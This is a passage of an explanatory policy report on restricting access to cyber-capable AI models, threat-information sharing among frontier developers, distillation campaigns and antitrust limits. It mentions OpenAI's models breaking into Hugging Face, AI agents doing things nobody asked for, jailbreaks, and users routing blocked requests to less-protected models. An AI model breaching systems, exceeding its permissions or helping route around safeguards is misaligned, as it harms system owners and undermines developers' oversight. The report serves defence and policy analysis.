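The mildest restriction is a safeguarded public version, which anyone can use but which has classifiers that block the most dangerous uses, as on Claude Fable. An identity check requires users to show a passport or register a business before the developer relaxes some of those blocks. Vetted access also requires applicants to explain what they do and why they need the model. In a staged release, a small group gets the model first and others follow over weeks or months. The strictest restriction is to withhold the model from everyone outside the company.

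A developer can also share a model's results without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't give Mythos any other instructions, such as to write an attack. This restriction lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because a list of flaws would also help someone who submitted code that wasn't theirs.

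### Project Glasswing and the defenders' head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that it said it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

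The aim was to give defenders a head start, because attackers could use the same abilities. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, tell the software's maintainers, write a fix and get users to install it. Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, and Anthropic thought the bottleneck was now checking and fixing them. Attackers can also study a released fix to find the flaw, then exploit it on systems that haven't installed the update. If attackers get a comparable model in six months and a hospital takes three months to install updates, only three months are left to find, confirm and fix the flaws.

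Anthropic announced in June that it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

Anthropic said at the time that no developer it knew of had safeguards good enough to release such abilities to everyone. It was able to release Fable 5 to the public within ten days because the model blocked dual-use cyber work in general, without separating defenders' requests from attackers'. Defenders who needed those abilities still had to get them some other way.

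### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

OpenAI relied more on users applying for access. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes an early version, in which researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less often, to vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) interpreted this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

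According to OpenAI's help pages, the programme now has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Organisations in Red can use GPT-5.6 Cyber but need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Buying a contract does not guarantee access to either tier.

OpenAI restricts its models' strongest cyber capabilities to the smallest group of users. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company planned a broad release of GPT-6 Astra in September, but that only a limited group of testers could use its full capabilities. In late November, most Blue users still had the standard safeguards on Astra and got fewer refusals only on other models, such as GPT-6 Sol.

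In August 2026, some users reported that OpenAI had removed their access without warning. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user described losing access to Daybreak Blue after having it for more than a month. Support staff blamed a technical issue that had affected a limited number of people and told the user to reapply. OpenAI then judged the user ineligible, and support said it could not restore the earlier approval. Two other users in the thread described similar losses.

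OpenAI has apologised for an error in its verification process and confirmed that it removed access from the affected individual accounts while correcting it. Nothing in the users' or OpenAI's version of events suggests that the company was punishing researchers for their work. The faulty process may have approved people who did not qualify, which would explain why some failed the second time, but OpenAI has not said so or disclosed how many accounts were affected. The users still have a fair complaint about how OpenAI handled the error, because its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

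OpenAI also tightened its rules for individual users that autumn. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and use a hardware-backed passkey, and that those who do not comply return to standard access.

### Export controls and the first release of GPT-5.6

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

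The trigger was apparently the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised it with the Treasury Secretary (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor flaws, all previously known. The order did not explain the security concern in detail. When the controls ended, the government still had not told Anthropic the reason (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

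On 26 June the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. That makes some sense, because Anthropic already knew who its Mythos users were, while Fable was open to the public.

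Near the end of June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI had not planned any restriction, but agreed to a staged release, starting with a small set of US organisations that the White House had vetted and approved. This arrangement went further than the voluntary pre-release testing that President Trump had requested earlier that month. OpenAI now offers GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards to people without special approval.

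### One model in two versions

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that by November the company was releasing the same model in two versions, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted users. Biologists and security professionals apply through separate programmes, and approval for security work does not loosen the biology safeguards.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules for security work in unusual detail. Since 6 October the programme has had three tiers, and Anthropic is moving Glasswing's members into the highest.

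| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Authorised attacks that test critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
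| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, as Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Everyone describes the security work they do. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs evidence of its record, such as a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A smaller firm without this can show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. In-house teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

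Anthropic relies on applicants' word for some rules, including whether they run background checks on their staff, but enforces others itself. Defense Access currently works only with access keys that expire within seven days, and the higher tiers don't allow such keys at all. These limits matter because anyone who stole a vetted customer's key would also get the looser safeguards.

Members must accept data retention, which for Mythos models lasts Anthropic's usual 30 days. Organisations that already have an exemption can keep zero retention for internal work, so Anthropic's investigators may have no stored conversations to review for some users with the loosest safeguards. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and damage to physical systems remain forbidden in every tier.

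Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It may also remove members who offer the service to customers without separate approval. If an organisation in one of the two higher tiers exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the rules describe no appeal for a member whose access Anthropic has withdrawn.

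Access has widened quickly. In April Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. By November an independent researcher with a passport and a paid account could apply for access to a stronger model and might get an answer in two days. The listed price had also fallen, from $25 to $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model.

### The August open letter

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations called for a surge in cyber defence. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* lists Google, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and the bank Citi among the signatories. They argued that defenders might have only months to prepare before AI-enabled attacks became far more common.

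In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories asked frontier developers for responsible access to models, significant funding, training and practical help, especially for critical services with small budgets. They also wanted developers to make AI agents traceable, invest in authorised testing, and share tools and threat assessments with governments, security partners and open-source software maintainers. They asked governments to help expand trusted-access programmes faster.

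The letter sets no deadlines for developers and, as The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* points out, contains no funding amounts. The signatories did not say who should count as a defender, who should decide, or what someone could do if refused access. No developer promised to delay a model if defenders were not ready for it. The signatories also did not expressly ask developers to share threat information with one another.

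Several signatories sell the AI models and security products that the letter urges others to use. Their advice may still be right, but giving it required little of them. Anthropic had made a more specific commitment six days earlier, when it offered $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software, although recipients can spend the credits only on Claude.

### Who benefits, and who decides

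Glasswing gave some of the world's largest companies months of access that their smaller competitors did not have, which is a clear commercial advantage whether or not such arrangements break competition law. The usual defense is that these companies maintain software everyone uses, so a fix from Microsoft or Apple also protects people who never had access to the model. That is a good reason to start with them, but their fixes do less for a small water company whose weak point is an old control system that only it uses.

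Part of Anthropic's answer for smaller defenders is to put Mythos inside products that security companies sell. This could reach many hospitals and utilities without giving each one direct access. It also brings more business to companies that already had a privileged relationship with Anthropic.

Defenders in poorer countries have had less access. OpenAI's programme is not available in every region, and individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key. When Commerce partly restored access to Mythos 5 in June, it did so only for US organisations, and the first release of GPT-5.6 was also limited to them. Glasswing has members in more than 15 countries, and Anthropic says it will expand further, but most countries still have no members. Patches to shared software do help anyone who installs them, in any country.

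Defenders who are denied access can turn to open-weight models. *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (Begeek, 2026) describes security researchers leaving restricted American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, defenders contained the breach with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its allies cited this as evidence that defenders need open tools. It is only one case, but it poses a problem for supporters of restricted access. If open models are good enough for serious defensive work, they are probably also useful to attackers, and restricting access may give defenders a shorter head start than the developers hope.

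Private companies also decide whom to trust, with little outside supervision. Developers can reply that they are the ones who see how people use their models, and that the government did no better in June. Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic at least publishes its criteria, so applicants know what evidence to provide.

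Published criteria do not help much if the developer applies them wrongly. For now, a researcher wrongly rejected by OpenAI's checks can at best apply again. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals and see confidential evidence that a developer would not want to show the applicant.

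## Sharing threat information with competing developers

When one developer bans a user or turns down an application, the person can still go to another developer. After Claude's classifiers blocked the virologists' requests, the operator of the platform they used sent such requests to a competitor's model. The Chinese dating-app studio used several developers' models from the start, and Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies.

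Developers can pass on warnings case by case, as OpenAI did with the Kenyan operator. They can also agree in advance on what they will share and how the others may use it. The Frontier Model Forum runs the main such agreement between frontier developers.

### The Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats to frontier AI and dangers from it. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year settling the agreement's scope and legal protections. The Forum had also tried briefing researchers at the other companies on Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports.

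The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who is responsible, their methods and any indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

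The Forum kept the scope narrow so that the information would reach the teams who could use it. The agreement therefore seems to leave out a lot of everyday misuse. For example, a romance scammer with a paid account may never attack the model or cause large-scale harm. Developers can still warn each other about him, but they would probably have to do so outside the agreement.

The agreement also limits what a recipient can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses:

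| Permitted use | What a member may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection, compile indicators and profile threat actors |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training to fix known safety gaps, including with artificial training data |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests and practice attacks |
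| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Study how to develop and test models safely |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Detect unusual behaviour, unauthorised access and possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

A member that learns about a flaw in a rival's model therefore isn't allowed to use it in a sales pitch. Other breaches would be harder to spot. For example, an engineer who has read about a competitor's unreleased capability may remember it when planning the next product, even if nobody passes the document on.

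Most of what members share is technical, but some records may include personal data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* mentions online identifiers, timestamps, users' prompts, and the model's answers. Recipients must keep personal data confidential and use it only for AI safety and security. The notice sets no fixed period for deleting the data. It lets people ask to see or correct their data, but someone who doesn't know that a developer has shared their prompts is unlikely to ask.

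### What members exchanged in the first year

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer dual-use questions about biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing the answers. In May the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

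Outsiders can't check whether the first-year results are as good as the Forum says, because it has not disclosed how many records members exchanged, which companies contributed them or how quickly the others acted. It also hasn't said how many accounts members closed because of a shared warning, or how many of those closures were mistakes. In May it said it hoped to publish more in the coming months, but by September the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed no further update on sharing.

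Several important developers are not members of the Forum, including xAI and the Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, counts xAI among the frontier companies in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. Including the Chinese developers would be difficult because current members accuse several of them of covertly copying the members' models.

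### What goes into a shared record

In the invented case of the man who extorted dental clinics, a useful record from the developer that caught him might contain enough for competitors to recognise him, but no more than they need to know.

| Part of the record | What the developer sends | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | His network addresses, the pattern in his account names and the dates he was active | Details of other customers who used the same addresses |
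| Behaviour | He sorted leaked logins, summarised stolen files and then asked for a letter demanding payment | The clinics' names and the patient records |
| Hashed prompts | Hashes of instructions that he pasted into every session | The readable text |
| The fix that worked | A classifier adjustment that catches this run of requests, and how many false alarms it caused | Wording that got past the old classifier |
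| Confidence | Strong evidence of extortion, weak evidence of his real name | Guesses about who he is |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, but nobody can simply turn the hash back into the text. A competitor that receives hashes of prompts can hash the prompts in its own records and look for matches without receiving the originals. If someone changes a single word of a prompt, however, the hash no longer matches, so hashes work best against automated operations that reuse the same instructions thousands of times. Hashes also protect some information poorly. For example, a computer can uncover a hashed payment card number by hashing every possible number until it finds a match.

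The description of his behaviour will probably stay useful longer than the addresses, which he can replace in an afternoon. Addresses can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a resale network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed one group's traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A competitor that blocked the network's addresses would also block many people unconnected to the group, although some of them might be breaking other rules.

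Including the fix makes a record more useful and often safer. A recipient who gets a jailbreak without a fix learns how to attack a model, but still has to work out a defence. For some dangers, a developer might share a classifier instead of the hazardous text it detects. The Forum's privacy notice lists safety classifiers among the things its sharing is meant to cover.

The sender should also remove commercial information, such as how much the man paid, which products he used most, or when the developer plans to release its next model. Investigators at competing developers don't need this information to find him, and sharing it could cause problems under competition law.

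Different recipients may need different parts of a record. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published web domains and app names that anyone could search for. It gave the identities of the apps' publishers directly to Apple and Google, which run the app stores and could act on them.

### How much sharing could help

An invented example illustrates the possible gain from sharing. Suppose a criminal uses three developers' models, and each developer has an independent 40% chance of detecting him. Without sharing, 40% of the developers stop him on average.

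Now suppose that a detection by one developer alerts all three, and they all ban him. He escapes only if all three miss him, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so he is stopped everywhere 78% of the time. Sharing doesn't make any developer better at detecting him. Without sharing, at least one would still detect him 78% of the time, but he could keep using any that missed him.

Mistakes spread in the same way. If three developers each wrongly flag 0.1% of innocent users, the chance that at least one flags a given innocent person is 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3%. Among a million innocent people who use all three models, each developer would wrongly flag about 1,000, but with automatic sharing about 3,000 would lose access to all three. Without automatic sharing, almost everyone wrongly banned by one developer could still use another's model.

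Recipients can avoid most of this harm by checking each alert before acting on it. Suppose they act on 90% of the correct alerts and 10% of the mistaken ones.

| | Average share of developers that stop the criminal | Innocent users wrongly flagged at each developer |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 40% | 0.1% |
| Automatic bans after any alert | 78% | 0.3% |
| Recipients check alerts first | 75% | 0.12% |

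Checking reduces the benefit by about three percentage points but removes about 90% of the extra mistakes. Although it also takes staff time and slows the response, it seems worthwhile for most kinds of misuse.

The example probably overstates the gain, because real detections are unlikely to be independent. Developers use similar classifiers and look for similar signs, so they tend to catch the same careless people and miss the same careful ones. Suppose half of all criminals are careless, with a 70% chance of detection at each developer, and half are careful, with a 10% chance. The average detection rate at each developer is still 40%. With automatic sharing, the developers would stop 97% of the careless criminals but only 27% of the careful ones, or 62% overall. The gain from sharing falls from 38 percentage points to 22, and it would be zero if the three developers always caught the same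 people.

False alarms also overlap. If one company's classifier flags a virologist's questions, the others probably will too, so sharing would add fewer wrongful bans than the example suggests. But an investigator who sees flags from three companies may treat them as three independent pieces of evidence when all three classifiers have made the same mistake.

Sharing threat information helps most when developers have different evidence. One might have a payment record, another a stolen key, and a third the text of an extortion letter.

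### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, has ordinary uses. Developers make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models this way, and academics often do it for research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses "adversarial" for distillation that often involves covert access and breaks the original developer's terms.

In February 2026, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google had also seen similar attempts by companies and researchers around the world. On the same day, OpenAI sent a memo to a congressional committee accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts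 to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

By September Anthropic had linked further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, including those three. It gave volumes for five of them:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
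| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the laboratories. For example, DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. The figures also don't show how much any of these companies' models improved.

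Anthropic's findings are a good practical reason for developers to share threat information. Investigators recognise a campaign by thousands of similar requests from linked accounts, and those accounts may be spread across several developers. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, then switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model because its staff thought those had weaker safeguards. In that campaign, the other developer's model solved the problems and Claude mostly graded the answers, so neither developer could see the whole operation alone. Several laboratories used the same resale networks, so an indicator from one campaign may help investigators find another. Anthropic says that in some of the February cases, industry partners confirmed its attribution because they had seen the same actors on their own services.

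In April Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment, according to the report as carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The exchange was still limited, partly because the companies were unsure what competition law allowed.

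The companies argue that copied models are a security risk because they lack safeguards. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) that states could use such models against the United States, and that criminals could use any released openly. Anthropic adds that in its own research, distillation helped a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. If so, a developer could not solve the problem just by blocking dangerous questions.

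Distillation also poses a commercial risk. Many Chinese models are open-weight and cheap to use, so a good copy could take customers from the company that paid to develop the original. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that US officials estimated that it cost American laboratories billions of dollars a year in lost profit. Just Security argues for government action on both commercial and security grounds, but considers the risk of frontier abilities reaching the Chinese military more fundamental than the companies' losses. Google described distillation mainly as theft of intellectual property and said that it does not usually put ordinary users at risk. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called the theft claim "somewhat loaded" and pointed out that Google was assessing threats to its own products.

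Toner thinks distillation gives Chinese developers some help but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She doubts that policies aimed only at distillation are wise, because they could take staff away from more important work, such as detecting Chinese use of AI in cyberattacks, and because safeguards against distillation are likely to flag legitimate customers too. The Forum also acknowledges that every method it describes has harmless uses. For example, a company that asks Claude to grade thousands of answers may be training a rival model or testing its own customer-service chatbot.

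Distillation is an awkward fit for an agreement that permits only safety and security uses, because the same shared record could keep a dangerous ability from spreading and keep a cheaper competitor out of the market. A wrongly flagged start-up might lose access to every leading American model at once, and the companies that shut it out would benefit. Developers could make such sharing easier to defend by limiting it to evidence of fraud, such as stolen cards and false identities, and by letting each company decide what to do about the account.

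Records of distillation campaigns also need especially careful editing. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had fed their own customers' conversations into Claude. Some of the conversations contained names, email addresses and company data, and the customers probably did not know that an American company had received them. Sharing those conversations with other developers would expose the customers again.

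### What older schemes achieved

Companies in other fields have shared threat information for much longer. In the United States, banks, power companies and other industries have information sharing and analysis centres, which pass warnings from each member to the others. The banks' centre dates from 1999. President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for a similar centre for AI, in part to deal with distillation.

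The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing service shows how threat sharing can go wrong. It passes cyber threat indicators between agencies and companies automatically, so it can handle large numbers of them. In 2020, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that many indicators came with too little context for recipients to act on. A second audit, in 2024, found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because a federal agency that the service relied on heavily had stopped contributing.

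Lantern, a child-safety programme, is a closer comparison for AI developers because its members also share information about their users. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in November 2023. Companies share signals such as usernames, email addresses and hashes of abuse images. A signal is not proof, and each recipient investigates under its own rules. During the pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared web addresses that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. The Tech Coalition reported that members acted against more than 100,000 accounts in 2024 with the help of Lantern's signals.

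Those figures give outsiders much more to judge than the Forum has published, though they don't show how many of the accounts the companies would have found anyway or how many they closed by mistake. The Forum could release similar totals without revealing jailbreaks or naming users.

AI developers also need to send more context with each record than Lantern's members do, and to check each record more carefully, because a prompt about network security or viruses is often legitimate. By contrast, an image that matches a known abuse file is strong evidence by itself, and possessing it is illegal in most countries.

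In August 2026 an Nvidia-led alliance of more than 120 organisations announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would include many more companies than the Forum does. Members would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange could publish tests and detection rules based on them (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The draft covers open and proprietary systems, and no single company could control the findings. SAFE's supporters are mostly concerned with AI agents that do things nobody asked for, but the same reports could help developers recognise deliberate misuse.

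Meserole argued in June that building on existing channels would be faster than creating new institutions. The argument is reasonable when a warning is urgent, since the Forum's members already have a legal agreement and know whom to call. It is weaker for findings needed by smaller companies and makers of open-weight models, most of which have no access to the Forum's channel.

### Noise, free-riding and leaks

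A developer that shares everything may help its competitors less than one that shares a few good records. If a company receives 500 alerts a week and spends 20 minutes on each, it needs more than four full-time investigators just to read them. Those investigators may also stop taking the alerts seriously if most are useless. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a company may share too little because nobody has decided who should receive a particular kind of information. It would help if developers agreed that each record must include at least the sender's confidence and a date after which recipients should delete the indicators.

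A member can free-ride on the agreement, because it benefits from the others' warnings whether or not it contributes any. Contributing takes investigators' and lawyers' time and may reveal an embarrassing weakness, so a company could save money by reading everything and sending nothing. If all six members did that, the agreement would be worthless. The Forum could count each member's contributions and show the figures to the others, but this could encourage members to send more low-value records. A strict rule that members must give as much as they receive would work badly, because a small developer has less misuse to find and may need the warnings most.

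A developer can also benefit from its competitors' warnings while spending little on its own safeguards. Zhipu switched to models that it thought were less protected, which suggests that some attackers will do the same when one company improves its defences. Sharing the fix as well as the warning makes it cheaper for other developers to match those defences.

A collection of jailbreaks would be very useful to an attacker, and every company that holds a copy could leak it. If each member had a hypothetical, independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with six members and 33% with twenty. Frontier developers do lose secrets. Toner mentions an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and a Google employee who took large amounts of confidential information about the company's AI chips.

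Members can reduce the danger by giving different people different amounts of detail. Most recipients need only the fix, the indicators and a general description of the attack. The developer that found the jailbreak can keep the working version to itself, and could test it on a competitor's model on request and report whether it succeeds.

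## Keeping cooperation within competition law

The Forum's members compete for many of the same customers, and agreements between competitors draw scrutiny under competition law. Some cooperation is probably lawful in the United States, such as warning rivals about an extortionist. But an agreement with rivals to hold back a new model could be among the most serious violations of antitrust law.

### The rule against restraining trade

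Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, has prohibited agreements in restraint of trade since 1890. Read literally, it would ban most contracts, since a company that promises its goods to one buyer can't sell them to another. Courts therefore prohibit only unreasonable restraints, and have two main ways of deciding which those are.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", because such agreements almost always harm competition. Competitors may not fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or agree to limit output. Anyone suing over such an agreement only has to prove that the companies made it. The companies can't argue in their defense that the price they fixed was fair.

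Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The party suing must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing choice. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product. The party suing can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a milder restriction. The outcome depends on facts such as market shares, so a company's lawyers can rarely approve a new proposal quickly.

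The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules, but states and private parties can sue too. A private party that wins can collect three times its losses.

Courts have been reluctant to accept safety as an excuse for competing less. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on its engineers bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous buildings. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful.

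EU law has a similar structure. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition by object or effect. Companies can justify a restriction if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission objected to the companies holding back a technology together, even though they had not fixed prices. This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI developers who want to jointly hold back a technology for better reasons, and a US exemption would not protect them in Europe.

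### Four examples, from safest to riskiest

Exchanging attack indicators is the safest of the four. A network address used by an extortionist reveals nothing about a developer's prices or plans, and receiving it doesn't change how a rival competes. There is also a precedent from 1925, when the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about builders who were using construction contracts to obtain more cement than they were entitled to, because the exchange helped the makers protect themselves from fraud. The risk rises if developers add commercial details.

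Agreeing on a common test is usually lawful too, but courts would look at it more closely. If developers all use the same test of how much their models help novices with virology, customers and governments can compare the results. But companies can use a safety standard to keep out a rival. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their supporters to vote down plastic conduit. An AI test that only the largest companies could afford to run might have a similar effect. The legal risk also grows if developers promise each other not to release a model that fails, because the test then limits what they sell.

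A joint refusal to serve a customer is a group boycott. Courts condemn some boycotts outright, especially when powerful companies cut a competitor off from something it needs, and judge others by their effects. An extortionist who is cut off is unlikely to sue and would have a poor case, but a start-up wrongly suspected of distillation would have a much better one because it competes with the companies that shut it out. Developers can avoid most of this risk if each investigates the warning and makes its own decision. In the cement case, the makers also exchanged lists of customers who were late with payments, and the Court noted that nobody had proved any agreement on how to treat those customers. If developers automatically banned a customer whenever another member sent an alert, that would look much more like an agreement.

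Jointly delaying a release is the riskiest form of cooperation because it withholds a product from every customer. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which argues for an exemption, acknowledges that coordinated limits on releases could resemble a restraint on output and so be illegal per se. It adds that public safety arguments fare badly even under the rule of reason. A developer can still delay its own model for as long as it likes if it makes that decision independently of its competitors.

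### Project Glasswing and excluded companies

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, raises a different problem. A security company left out of the programme could argue that Anthropic helped its rivals find and fix flaws months before it could, and that it lost customers as a result.

The excluded company suffers a real commercial injury, but its antitrust claim is probably weak. US law generally lets a company choose its customers, so the excluded company would need evidence of something more, such as an agreement among Glasswing's partners to keep competitors out. It could also argue that Anthropic had monopoly power and was using the programme to preserve it, but that would be difficult to show while OpenAI and Google sell comparable models. Anthropic has also widened access several times since April. The claim would be stronger if existing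 partners had a say in who could join, so Anthropic has a good legal reason to make those decisions alone.

Lawyers also worry about lawsuits from competitors. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that their deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out rival chatbots. The suit was about a commercial contract, not safety, but a company outside the Forum, as xAI is, might well sue if it thought the members were coordinating against it.

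### The existing guidance

Companies once had the same worry about sharing information on computer attacks. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that lawyers had been advising companies against sharing cyber threat information with competitors, and responded with a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". According to an analysis on Mondaq, the statement concerned technical information, such as threat indicators and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers or strategic plans.

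The statement described how two agencies intended to enforce the law. It could not stop a state or a private company from suing, although a court might find it persuasive. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allows private companies to exchange cyber threat information, or help each other, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law.

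The Act probably protects some of what frontier developers share. If a gang uses Claude to break into hospital computers, its network addresses are ordinary cyber threat information. A pattern of worrying questions about biological viruses is much harder to fit under the Act, because nobody is attacking a computer. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, so it may not cover a warning about a romance scammer with a paid chatbot account.

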